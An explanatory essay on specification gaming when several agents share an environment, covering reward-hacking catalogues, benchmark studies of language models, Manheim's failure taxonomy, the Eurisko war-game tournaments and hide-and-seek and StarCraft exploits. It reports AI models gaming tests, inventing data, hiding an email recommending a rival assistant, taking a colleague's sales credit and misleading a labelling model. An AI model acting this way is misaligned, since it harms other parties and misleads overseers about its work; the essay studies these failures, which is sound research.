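# Specification gaming among several agents: when an AI system exploits the rules of a shared environment at others' expense

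## Specification gaming, and what changes when others share the environment

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective or rule in a way that defeats what it was for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework: the answers are right and the student has learned nothing. In artificial intelligence the term, like its near-synonym "reward hacking", mostly describes systems that learn by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to obtain as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward stands in for something the designers want and cannot easily measure. A good enough learner tends to find the places where the two come apart. (There are formal results on when a reward leaves no such gap, and the conditions are demanding.)

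Most research on specification gaming looks at one system and one designer. But AI systems increasingly act in environments they share with other agents and people, such as markets, games and codebases. The rules of a shared environment determine what each party may do, what the consequences are and how actions count towards a score. People often write these rules to reduce conflict, such as a right of way at a junction, a catch limit in a fishery or an auction instead of a scramble. If one party learns to benefit by following only the letter of a rule, the others may be harmed, so a rule meant to reduce conflict can create a new way to do harm.

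### The boat and the brick

The best-known example of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, went the wrong way and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

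In the other classic example, Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. In Krakovna and colleagues' retelling, the arm earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. Stacking the red brick on the blue one raises that face, but so does turning the red brick upside down, which is much easier, so the agent did that instead. A fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. These conditions are easy to overlook until someone has seen the agent flip the brick.

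In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several scattered lists of specification gaming cases into one public catalogue of about 30 examples and invited people to send in more. By 2020 it held around 60. The catalogue is persuasive largely because it has so many examples. People shown one loophole tend to reply that the designer should have closed it, but that reply is less convincing after fifty. Krakovna and colleagues also defined task specification broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward.

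A second collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August 2026, with Krakovna as a co-author. It contains 26 stories, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers who were there, and has an open repository for more. Dharna, Lu and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments but acknowledge that the border is fuzzy. CoastRunners is an example, because the same reward would probably not have produced a boat that went in circles if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon.

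The collection is not limited to toy tasks. One reinforcement learning controller steadied the plasma in a fusion reactor by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This worked, but it strained the machine so much that the physicists who ran the reactor asked the team not to do it again. In another case, a language model wrote programming puzzles that were supposed to cover many different skills, and a second model labelled each puzzle by the skills it required. The first model began to claim, in comments at the top of simple scripts, that they needed advanced techniques, and the second model copied those claims into its labels. The first model had gamed another agent's judgement, and the researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model. Several other stories come from training games with two or more agents, including hide-and-seek.

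### How often current models do it

Anecdotes have no denominator. A list of 60 cannot tell how often a system that has the chance to game a task will take it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, set out to measure this for reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. They built eight settings, each with an opening to score well by doing something the developers or users did not intend:

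- Customer service: the model is supposed to offer every customer a link for rating it, and can leave the link out when the customer is angry.
- Data entry: one of the task files is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes the format check.
- Email assistant: the model can hide an email that recommends a better assistant.
- Sales: the model can log invalid sales to reach its quota.
- Coding, in an easy and a hard version: one of the tests expects a wrong output, and the model can write code that passes it anyway.
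- Multiple choice, in two versions: the prompt promises the most points for a wrong answer, or a high reward for a misaligned action.

Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of these settings. Average rates were highest for the easy coding problems, the multiple-choice questions where a wrong answer scored well, and the sales task. xAI's Grok 4 gamed most, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least.

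The researchers tested how reinforcement learning affects the rate of gaming by comparing four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by adding reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent of its starting value. The 32 per cent figure probably understates the effect, because the starting model in that pair had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained this way. Without that pair, the smallest rise is 56 per cent. The increase averaged 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere, which fits training that included a good deal of mathematics and code. Some of the rise presumably reflects greater competence, since the weaker models sometimes could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it.

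When the researchers told models not to use the specific exploit available to them, gaming dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the coding settings. A real-world operator would also have to know about an exploit in advance to write such a specific instruction.

More training on the task does not reliably stop specification gaming either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models, with no practice, gamed several text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzle worlds that pair a visible reward with a hidden safety score. Reinforcement learning did not fix this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because a model that starts out fairly competent settles on a locally rewarding strategy before it finds the safe one.

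*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, each with a clear expectation of honest work and an opportunity to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. In coding, rates have fallen sharply. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited software tasks that agents had passed and confirmed reward hacking on 73 per cent of those tasks for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 68 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against 11 per cent for the later Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The test set-ups differed between models, so the comparison is rough, but *CheatBench* found nearly the same rates for the two later models on software engineering, at 10 per cent and zero respectively.

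The improvement looks narrow, however. In the same benchmark, Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of a knowledge-work task where the shortcut was to use a competitor's finished work. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 70 per cent of runs of a protein-design task where the shortcut was to use a colleague's file. Both models seem to have stopped looking up the official fix in a project's history but still take other shortcuts.

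### When the loss falls on someone else

The tasks involving a competitor's work and a colleague's file differ from the boat and brick tasks because the work and the file belong to someone else. The people who rewarded the robot arm for the height of the brick's bottom face also wanted the bricks stacked, so they bore the loss themselves and could rewrite the reward. When other parties share the environment, the loss can fall on someone who did not write the rule and cannot change it.

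The sales task of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues includes a clear example of gaming at a colleague's expense. The model plays a sales representative on the last day of the quarter, $45,000 short of quota, with one valid sale worth about $30,000. Four other email threads offer sales that it should not log. In one, the customer explicitly asks for the order to go to a colleague, Sarah Kim. If the model logs that order as its own, the employer still has the sale but Kim loses the credit. The researchers counted any run that reached the quota as gaming, whichever invalid sale it used, so their rate combines taking a colleague's credit with violations such as an excessive discount, where the employer bears the cost.

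People and agents who share an environment also respond to what others do in it. The targets in the lagoon came back at the same spots however often the boat hit them, but a colleague who keeps losing orders will start logging them earlier or stop sharing leads. In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each situation. Dharna and colleagues explain that a change in one agent's policy changes which policy is best for the rest. A repair that works against the agents' current behaviour may therefore fail once they adapt to it.

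One example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Agents that learned independently defected continuously. Researchers then trained agents that took into account how their own moves would change what the opponent learned. These agents learned tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and defecting only in response to a defection. A later method based on a similar idea produced an extortion strategy, which secures its user the larger share of whatever the two players gain. An agent's ability to shape how others learn can therefore lead to either cooperation or exploitation.

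*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) is an early attempt to classify failures between agents. It sorts them into five classes, two of which require no ill will. In one of these, accidental steering, several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, two price-setting programs on Amazon, each following a simple formula, drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If each program sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, the prices climb without limit when the product of the two multiples is greater than one. In Manheim's general version, each agent can shift some measure by an amount too small to do damage, but the combined shifts cross a threshold beyond which improving the measure makes the result worse.

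Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals clash. In Manheim's example, scientists who would all benefit from one another's work compete for a fixed pool of research funding. In the model, each receives a share proportional to what they spend on bidding. If everyone doubles their bid, the shares stay the same and everyone has less left for research.

The remaining three classes have a victim and an opponent:

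- Adversarial optimisation: the opponent knows how the victim makes decisions and steers it into situations that it handles badly. A trader makes a burst of real trades to lure others into buying, then profits from the price movement.
- Input spoofing and filtering: the opponent feeds the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews or market orders that it means to cancel, or hides true evidence by trading in private venues.
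- Goal co-option: the opponent controls something the victim's system runs on or relies on. In a "label flipping" attack, it changes a limited number of the labels in the training data, and the victim's classifier gets much worse.

Manheim also discusses a case involving a regulator, which comes closest to the gaming of a shared rule. Some electricity markets set output and prices by a known optimisation procedure. A company that owns plants or power lines can time its maintenance around that procedure to move prices in its favour. Enron did this, legally by Manheim's account. The procedure was meant to run the market efficiently, and the buyers of the power presumably paid the difference.

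Manheim argues that such failures are unavoidable. Every agent works with a model simpler than the system it acts in, and that system includes other agents with models of their own, so there will always be situations the model gets wrong. This is a convincing argument that failures will occur, but it gives little indication of how often or how badly. The support consists of toy models and scattered cases, which Manheim himself judged minimally disruptive as of 2019. One practical point still holds: limiting how hard an agent optimises may stop it from exploiting others, but does not protect it from others who accept no such limit.

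The list leaves out cases where agents coordinate to manipulate a system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a later and broader survey, has a category for them. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, where collusion means coordination between agents that are supposed to compete or check one another.

Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure also has a gap. It covers cases where an agent's own behaviour ends up hurting that agent because of what others did, as when a trading program falls for a trick. It fits badly when someone reads the situation correctly, makes the best choice available and still loses because another party has found a way to exploit the rule. Manheim mentions in passing that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms too. Such losses are likely to occur in those mechanisms.

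### Worse off than what?

An exploit comes at another party's expense if it leaves that party worse off than under a stated baseline. After a rule change, two natural baselines are what the party got under the old rules and what it would get if participants followed the new rules in line with what their makers wanted to achieve. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the two baselines work.

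A robot and a person repeatedly meet at a passage too narrow for both. Each can go or yield. The table gives the robot's payoff first and the person's second.

| | Person goes | Person yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot goes | −10, −10 | 3, 0 |
| Robot yields | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Under the old rules nobody has priority. We can work out what each party can expect by finding an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. If the other party goes with probability *p*, going is worth −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 13*p*, on average, and yielding is worth 1 − *p*. A party will mix the two only if they are worth the same, so 3 − 13*p* = 1 − *p*, and *p* = 1/6. In this symmetric equilibrium each side goes one time in six and expects 5/6, about 0.83, for a total of 1.67. The two collide once in 36 meetings.

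Now the building's manager paints a line on the floor and gives priority to whoever crosses it first. The robot learns to put a wheel over the line well before it is ready to pass, and gets priority every time.

| | Collisions | Robot | Person | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 1 in 36 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| New rule, robot's wheel over the line early | none | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| New rule, the two take turns | none | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

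A manager who tracks only collisions and total benefit will see a success and cannot tell the second row from the third. But the person's benefit has fallen from 0.83 to 0. The person did not make a mistake by yielding, because when the robot is going, yielding is worth 0 and going is worth −10.

Here the person is worse off by both baselines, losing 0.83 compared with the old rules and 1.5 compared with turn-taking. But the two baselines can give different results. Suppose the robot creeps forward less often and takes priority in two meetings out of three. The person then gets 3 in every third meeting, an average of 1, which is more than the 0.83 under the old rules but less than the 1.5 under fair turn-taking. The robot's owner can truthfully say that the new rule has left everyone better off, even though the person would also be telling the truth if they complained of being cheated. The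 baselines conflict in this way whenever the person's share of the crossings is between 5/18 (about 28 per cent) and one half.

The two comparisons can also conflict in the other direction. In another equilibrium of the old game, the robot always yields and the person always goes. If the two had settled into that habit, the person got 3 at every meeting, and honest turn-taking under the new rule halves that. The person is worse off than under the old rules, although nobody has gamed anything. A comparison with the old rules therefore includes losses caused by the rule change itself, while a comparison with the rule's purpose is meant to isolate the effect of the gaming.

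The second comparison is only as reliable as the evidence about the rule's purpose. If the manager wanted fair turns, the robot's early wheel is specification gaming. If the manager only wanted to end collisions and did not care who went first, the robot has served the rule's purpose, and the person still loses 0.83, but not because of gaming. Rule-makers often leave no clear record of which purpose they had in mind. The old-rules baseline avoids this problem but requires a good estimate of what people were getting before, which in the passage depended on which equilibrium they were in.

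All of this also assumes that the person's behaviour stays the same, which is unlikely. Someone who keeps losing the passage can learn to stick a foot over the line early too. If the two become equally good at it, each gets priority half the time, which is worth 1.5, minus what they lose by hurrying and paying attention to the race. Once that loss exceeds 0.67 per meeting, both are worse off than before the manager painted the line, even though they still have not collided.

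## A war-game tournament that changed its rules: Eurisko, 1981 and 1982

In 1981 a player using a computer program called Eurisko won a war-game tournament with a fleet the organisers considered bizarre. They responded by changing many of the rules in 1982, but the same player won again.

The game was Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game published by Game Designers' Workshop. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships, and the fleets then fight in pairs. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a six-round knockout tournament in San Mateo, California, over the Fourth of July weekend in 1981. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper about his program, reports that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen anyone play it.

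That mattered less than it might seem, because the designs of the two fleets decided most battles and the tactics were trivial. The difficulty was the number of possible designs. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets.

### How the program searched

Eurisko stored everything it worked with as "concepts", records with named slots. Lenat typed in 146 of them for this game, from agility and armour to the various kinds of damage. The record for the energy gun had slots for its weapon class, its attack table and its worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 for how useful the gun was to a ship. The worth started at 500. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Almost all the simulated ships then carried that armour, ships with energy guns kept losing, and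 the gun's worth fell to 100.

Eurisko's rules of thumb, or heuristics, were concepts too, so the program could revise them in the same way. It designed two fleets, simulated a battle and listed the differences between winner and loser. From these it framed several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winning design, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that obeyed one and broke the others, and had them fight. One resulting rule was that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not quite at it. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, put the total at about 10,000 battles, each taking two to thirty minutes.

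Heuristics could also game the worth values. Johnson describes a run in which the worth of one new heuristic kept rising, as if it had made a great discovery. Every concept had a slot naming its creator, and all the heuristic did was find the new concepts with the highest worth and put its own name in that slot. Whatever had produced those concepts lost the credit, as the colleague did when a language model logged her sale as its own.

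### Ninety-six slow ships

Lenat started the program with a fleet of about twenty large ships, fairly fast and moderately armoured, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run a mathematical model and concluded that the best possible fleet was about twenty giant ships. Most human entrants brought similar fleets.

Eurisko's fleet ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. According to the ship-by-ship breakdown in *Note to Self* (2025), a war-gamer's blog post, 75 belonged to a single class of missile ships built out of hollowed asteroids, which made cheap hulls. The first battle was typical. Lenat gives the number of ships left on each side:

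| | Lenat | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

Lenat had lost 50 ships and sunk 19, and he won in the next exchange. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion on a Traveller players' forum, Pete attributes the win to Lanchester's law, a model of attrition in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Twice as many ships fire twice as many shots and take twice as long to destroy. Lenat had 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8 squared is about 23, so each of the opponent's large ships needed to be 23 times as effective as one of Lenat's small ships to break even. In the first exchange, each large ship sank 0.75 of an enemy ship and each small ship sank 0.052, a ratio of only about 14.

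The features described so far are just good design. Others look more like specification gaming, since they met the letter of rules meant to model a battle but made no sense as ways to fight one. Most of the ships had, among their 50 or so weapon batteries, a single laser that was useless in combat but absorbed damage because of how the rules allotted hits. The rules also cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten when it took a crew hit. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

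Eurisko's oddest find was the "lifeboat", a tiny, extremely agile ship. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet could not be finished off because it included one that none of the winner's weapons could hit. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of its fleet, then looked for something that could destroy one in case an opponent used one too. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible guidance computer and one huge accelerator, a weapon that was easy to aim but did nothing to heavy armour.

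Lenat needed the lifeboat only in the final. The other finalist also had slow, heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but no fast ships and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only the lifeboat in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and then start the battle again, as often as necessary. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

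Eurisko's share of the credit is debatable. Lenat read the results about every twelve hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, but maintained that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post, suggests that the win had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, and that any program able to simulate many battles might have found a winning fleet. There is some evidence for this view, because the other finalist arrived at a similar fleet, as far as anyone knows, without Eurisko, though it lacked the lifeboat and the ship designed to destroy it.

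### The draft of February 1982

A draft of new tournament rules has survived in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, with a file date of 4 February 1982. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, lists fifteen points, and two people who appear only as "BE" and "THS" added comments. Most of the points that bear on Lenat's fleet have a clear counterpart in its tactics:

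| Tactic in 1981 | Proposal in the draft | In force in 1982? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massed missiles, which weigh nothing and never run out | Three-missile turrets carry enough for ten turns, larger missile bays enough for 30, and extra missiles take up space | Unclear |
| A lifeboat that nothing can hit | A roll of 12 on two dice always hits a fighter | Unclear |
| Repairs behind the lifeboat | No repairs in tournament play | Yes, according to Lenat |
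| A single laser that soaks up hits | One hit destroys a turret battery outright, except on ships under 500 tons | Unclear |
| Very heavy armour | Some dice rolls wear armour down or allow a second roll against less of it | Unclear |
| Small weapons that quickly disable the enemy's big guns | Only one weapon hit in 20 counts against a ship's main gun | Unclear |
| Fuel tanks that ships drop on the way to battle | Players must provide tugs for the tanks, and only ships that can still make an interstellar jump count at the end | Unclear; the tanks themselves stayed legal until 1983 |

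Housman does not mention Lenat or Eurisko, however, and was evidently responding to a whole year of play. In the draft, Housman complains of games that ran for 400 or 550 turns without a result. Those cannot have been Lenat's, since most of his opponents resigned within minutes. Some of the proposals would also have done little harm to the 1981 fleet. For example, the battle in the first table ended after five exchanges of fire, and a turret's supply would have lasted ten turns.

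The "impossible to hit" fix would have done more. Two dice come up 12 once in 36 rolls on average, so a fleet firing 100 batteries at a lifeboat could expect nearly three hits a turn. BE wanted to go further and let any attacker who rolled a 12 roll again with a bonus of 6, so that any ship could be hit.

To settle endless games, Housman proposed a time limit on each turn and a set of loss tables that priced every damaged engine, gun and computer. Players would add the damage to the original price of all destroyed and abandoned ships, then divide the total by the cost of the fleet. The side with the lower percentage would win. BE asked whether there would also be a limit of thirty turns. Such a limit would have made the threat that won the 1981 final much weaker, because a player hiding behind a lifeboat could no longer wait indefinitely for the battle to turn.

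Two other proposals were classed as extra tactical detail, in a game that Housman thought gave players too few choices once combat began. Neither was a response to Lenat's tactics. One let players abandon ships damaged in combat. The other, BE's note on calculating "fleet agility", would count only ships in the battle line, in the reserve line or out on a raid.

### Did the second fleet sink its own ships?

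The best-known story about Eurisko concerns 1982. Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, says the new rules made fleet agility a criterion for success, so fleets could no longer just sit there. He quotes Lenat on the program's solution: "if any of our ships got damaged it would sink itself". This brought fleet agility back up. If true, the story is a very clear example of a rule change opening a new exploit.

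The scuttling has long puzzled players. One of them pointed out to Pete that the standard rules have no provision for it, and Pete guessed that a referee had made a ruling on the day or that there was a special rule about fleet agility. The draft gives some basis for both guesses, since it would let a player give up a damaged ship and would leave that ship out of the agility calculation.

The draft does not define fleet agility, but the story only makes sense if it means the agility of the slowest ship. If a fleet has 89 ships with an agility of 5 and one that has been slowed to 1, getting rid of the slowed ship raises the minimum from 1 to 5. It raises the average only from 4.96 to 5, which is hardly worth losing a ship for. The change in the minimum would matter because, under the draft, ships may raid the enemy's reserve line only if their agility is at least 2 above that of the enemy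 fleet. Getting rid of the slowed ship would therefore raise the agility raiders need from 3 to 7.

Abandoning the ship would still count as a loss. Housman writes that abandoned ships "do not count for victory conditions", which on its own could be read as letting players erase their losses by abandoning every ship that had been hit. But the loss tables count abandoned ships at their full original value. In a fleet of 90, that is 1.1 per cent of the total for each ship. This only matters if the match is decided by counting losses, and Lenat's matches tended to end in resignation or destruction long before that.

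The abandonment rule could have allowed the tactic. It would also have made it less strange than it sounds, since real navies have abandoned ships too damaged to bring home. Lenat's phrase "sink itself", from 27 years later, may well describe what the draft calls abandonment. BE's scheme offered a less drastic way to get the same effect, by letting ships fall back beyond the reserve line, where they would no longer count towards fleet agility. That took longer and could expose them to fire.

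It is unclear how many of the draft's changes were adopted. Housman had tried them only in consolation rounds, the games for players already out of the tournament, and intended to keep them there until someone officially adopted them. Lenat confirms only one of them for 1982, the ban on repairs. He adds that the rule changes had made large weapons much cheaper, a change not in the draft, so the final rules probably differed from it. He told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament.

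In his 1983 paper, Lenat describes the 1982 fleet and takes obvious pleasure in other loopholes, but he does not mention ships sinking themselves. Nor does Johnson in his 1984 article. A later page of the forum discussion, *Eurisko and TCS*, has a version in which Lenat shoots his own slowest ship, but gives no source.

The 2009 account is also unreliable on points that can be checked. Lenat describes the 1981 ships as having powerful weapons and "absolutely no defense", but the accounts from 1983 and 1984 both describe heavy armour and many small weapons. The 1982 fleet was unarmoured, but it was also very fast, and the ships in the 2009 account could not move. The account seems to combine memories of the two years. Gladwell also writes that Lenat gave the program no advice, which is hard to reconcile with the 60/40 split. He says the program ran for about a month on a hundred computers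 for ten hours a night, which would be around 30,000 machine-hours. In 1983, Lenat put the total for all of Eurisko's work on the game at 1,300.

The draft also complicates the story of the last-minute rules. The surviving copy was among Lenat's own files, so although the final rules may well have come late, he apparently had an early version of the proposals five months before the tournament. BE's notes refer to conversations with Housman about the changes.

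Until recently nobody could check any of this against the program, because Lenat had not released the code and said in later years that he had kept no copy. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding it in the Stanford archive in November 2023. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death that year. The program now runs again, and *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running it on a modern computer. The archive also holds files related to Traveller, which the people working on the code had promised to release later, according to the forum post *eurisko lives*. *Note to Self* reported in March 2025 that a search for the 1982 list of ships, which might settle the matter, had failed.

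It is clearer that the new rules did not stop Lenat from finding loopholes. By his account, they made many of the old designs illegal or useless but opened up "a different collection of rule synergies". Most of the new ships were very fast and had no armour. Eurisko also used the nearly-extreme rule to design a ship with practically no defence, and the opponent in the 1982 final resigned because of it without firing a shot. Lenat does not explain which rules combined to make that ship so strong.

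Some of the shift may have come from a planned rise in technology level rather than from the repairs to the rulebook. According to players in the thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, the published rules had always raised the level each year, from 12 in 1981 to 13 in 1982, and engine power and large guns are much cheaper at level 13. That would account for the cheaper weapons Lenat noticed and at least part of the move from armour to speed. If the organisers also adopted Housman's proposals for wearing armour down, those would have further favoured speed over armour.

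### What the other players lost

Lenat won six knockout rounds in each tournament, so he directly eliminated six people each year. They lost a chance at the title and a weekend's play for which they had prepared a fleet. Most matches took two to four hours, but most of Lenat's were over in minutes. The clearest loser was probably the runner-up of 1981, who had realized that the conventional wisdom about big ships was wrong but never got to fight the final. Pete thinks the referee should have disallowed the lifeboat and let the two fleets fight, though he adds that Lenat might have won anyway.

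It is harder to say whether the 1982 entrants were made worse off. They did no worse than under the old rules, since Lenat had won under those too, but they lost the more open contest that the new rules were supposed to bring. Counting that as a loss assumes that the organisers wanted fleets resembling a plausible navy to have a fair chance. Their reactions suggest this, but it isn't in any surviving rule.

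Lenat did not clearly break any rule either. In one discussion thread, some players still argue that his 1981 fleet should have been disqualified because it relied on drop tanks to meet the required jump distance, and so might have had no way home. Others reply that the tanks were legal until 1983. Lenat's paper supports the reply, since it lists the ban on drop tanks among the changes for 1983.

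Lenat told Gladwell that people laughed at his fleet at first, started complaining to the judges around the fourth round, and in some cases got very angry when he won the second time. He said the directors told him that weird computer-designed fleets were not really in the spirit of the tournament. He had told Johnson a similar story in 1984, saying that the directors would discontinue the event if he entered and won in 1983. In his paper, he was still looking forward to the new rules, which would have forced a complete redesign. He did not enter again, so nobody found out whether Eurisko could have exploited a third set of rules.

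## Repaired rules in training games: hide-and-seek, StarCraft and PAIRED

Researchers who train agents in a simulator can change a rule at any time and soon see how the agents respond, whereas the organisers of Lenat's tournament could change their rules only once a year. In one OpenAI experiment, agents played more than 130 million games in 34 hours. The collection by Dharna and colleagues includes accounts, some of them first-hand, of three training environments from 2019 and 2020 in which agents found exploits that the designers had not foreseen.

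### Hide-and-seek, 2019

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team received rewards, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

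The reward did not mention boxes or ramps. Agents learned to use them because each team's progress gave the other a harder problem:

| Games played | What the agents had learned |
| --- | --- |
| Early games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
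| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box |
| About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes as well before building |

(The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.) The researchers had expected no new strategies once the ramps were locked, but seekers could still climb a locked ramp. A seeker dragged a box next to one, went up the ramp and got onto the box, which was too high to climb directly. Then it grabbed the box underneath it and rode it around. The simulator moved an agent by applying a force to its body, even when the agent wasn't touching the ground, and a box that the agent had grabbed moved with it. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because their feet would push the crate backwards as hard as they pushed themselves forwards.

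This reduced the hiders' reward, which kept falling even after they had found the defence. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. The same neural network played both sides, though, so it gained as a seeker whatever reward it lost as a hider.

### Walls around the arena

Box surfing was a response to the hiders' strategy and did not depend on any repair by the researchers. The lack of an edge to the arena in the first versions is more relevant to what repairs do. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, hidden behind it, so that they always won. Packt Hub, a trade site that repeated the captions from OpenAI's post, says hiders learned this only "in rare cases", with a box. Both may be right, if hiders rarely found the trick but always won once they did.

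The researchers put walls around the arena and gave agents a reward of −10 for going outside an 18-metre square. The hiders then learned to force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. The penalty applied only to agents, so it didn't cover ramps. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

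The repair of adding walls changed how hiders deprived the seekers of their best tool, but the opportunity was already there. In an open arena, a hider could presumably have dragged the ramp far away instead of pushing it through a wall. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside, though they do not say whether the vanishing ramps were the reason. Nobody could lock a ramp in that version, and hiders pulled the ramp into their own room and blocked the doors.

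A variant of the game gives better evidence, because the researchers tried it with several versions of one rule. Seekers collected food pellets, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. A "boundary penalty" of −1 for hiders who came too close to the wall was supposed to keep them near the food, and its timing made a difference:

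| Boundary penalty | Training needed, in samples | How the hiders trapped the seekers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the corner with them |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | The hiders built the trap and got out |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

The penalty made the strategy slower to learn but never removed it. That isn't surprising, because the rule that gave the hiders a fair start also left the seekers helpless, unable to move while the hiders could, and no version of the boundary penalty changed that. The researchers had not aimed the penalty at the trapping, so this is not a failed repair in the strict sense, but it shows how an agent can work around a new penalty when the old opportunity remains.

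### StarCraft, 2019

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small battles from the video game StarCraft II into a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing training methods. On one side, a separate learning agent controls each unit and sees only what is nearby. The game's built-in AI, which follows a script and does not learn, controls the enemy.

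Agents that have not learned to fight rarely win, so rewarding only wins gives them little to learn from. The researchers therefore also rewarded the team for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that absorb damage before their health does and that regenerate if the units aren't hit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover and attack again.

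Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it immediately earns the agents 150. If they strip the shield and let it fully recover *n* times before the kill, they earn 150 + 50*n*. The benchmark scales its reward so that destroying the whole enemy army should earn at most 20, including bonuses. If this enemy is the whole army, a single full recharge brings the total to 26.7, ignoring bonuses. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that regeneration can push the total above 20.

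Waiting was risky because a battle that ran out of time counted as a defeat. According to *JaxMARL* (2023), shields recharge only after ten seconds out of combat, so every unit in range also had to hold its fire. However, according to *UneVEn* (2020), the benchmark's default reward was deliberately designed without a penalty for losing one's own units, which made the battles solvable for the standard methods.

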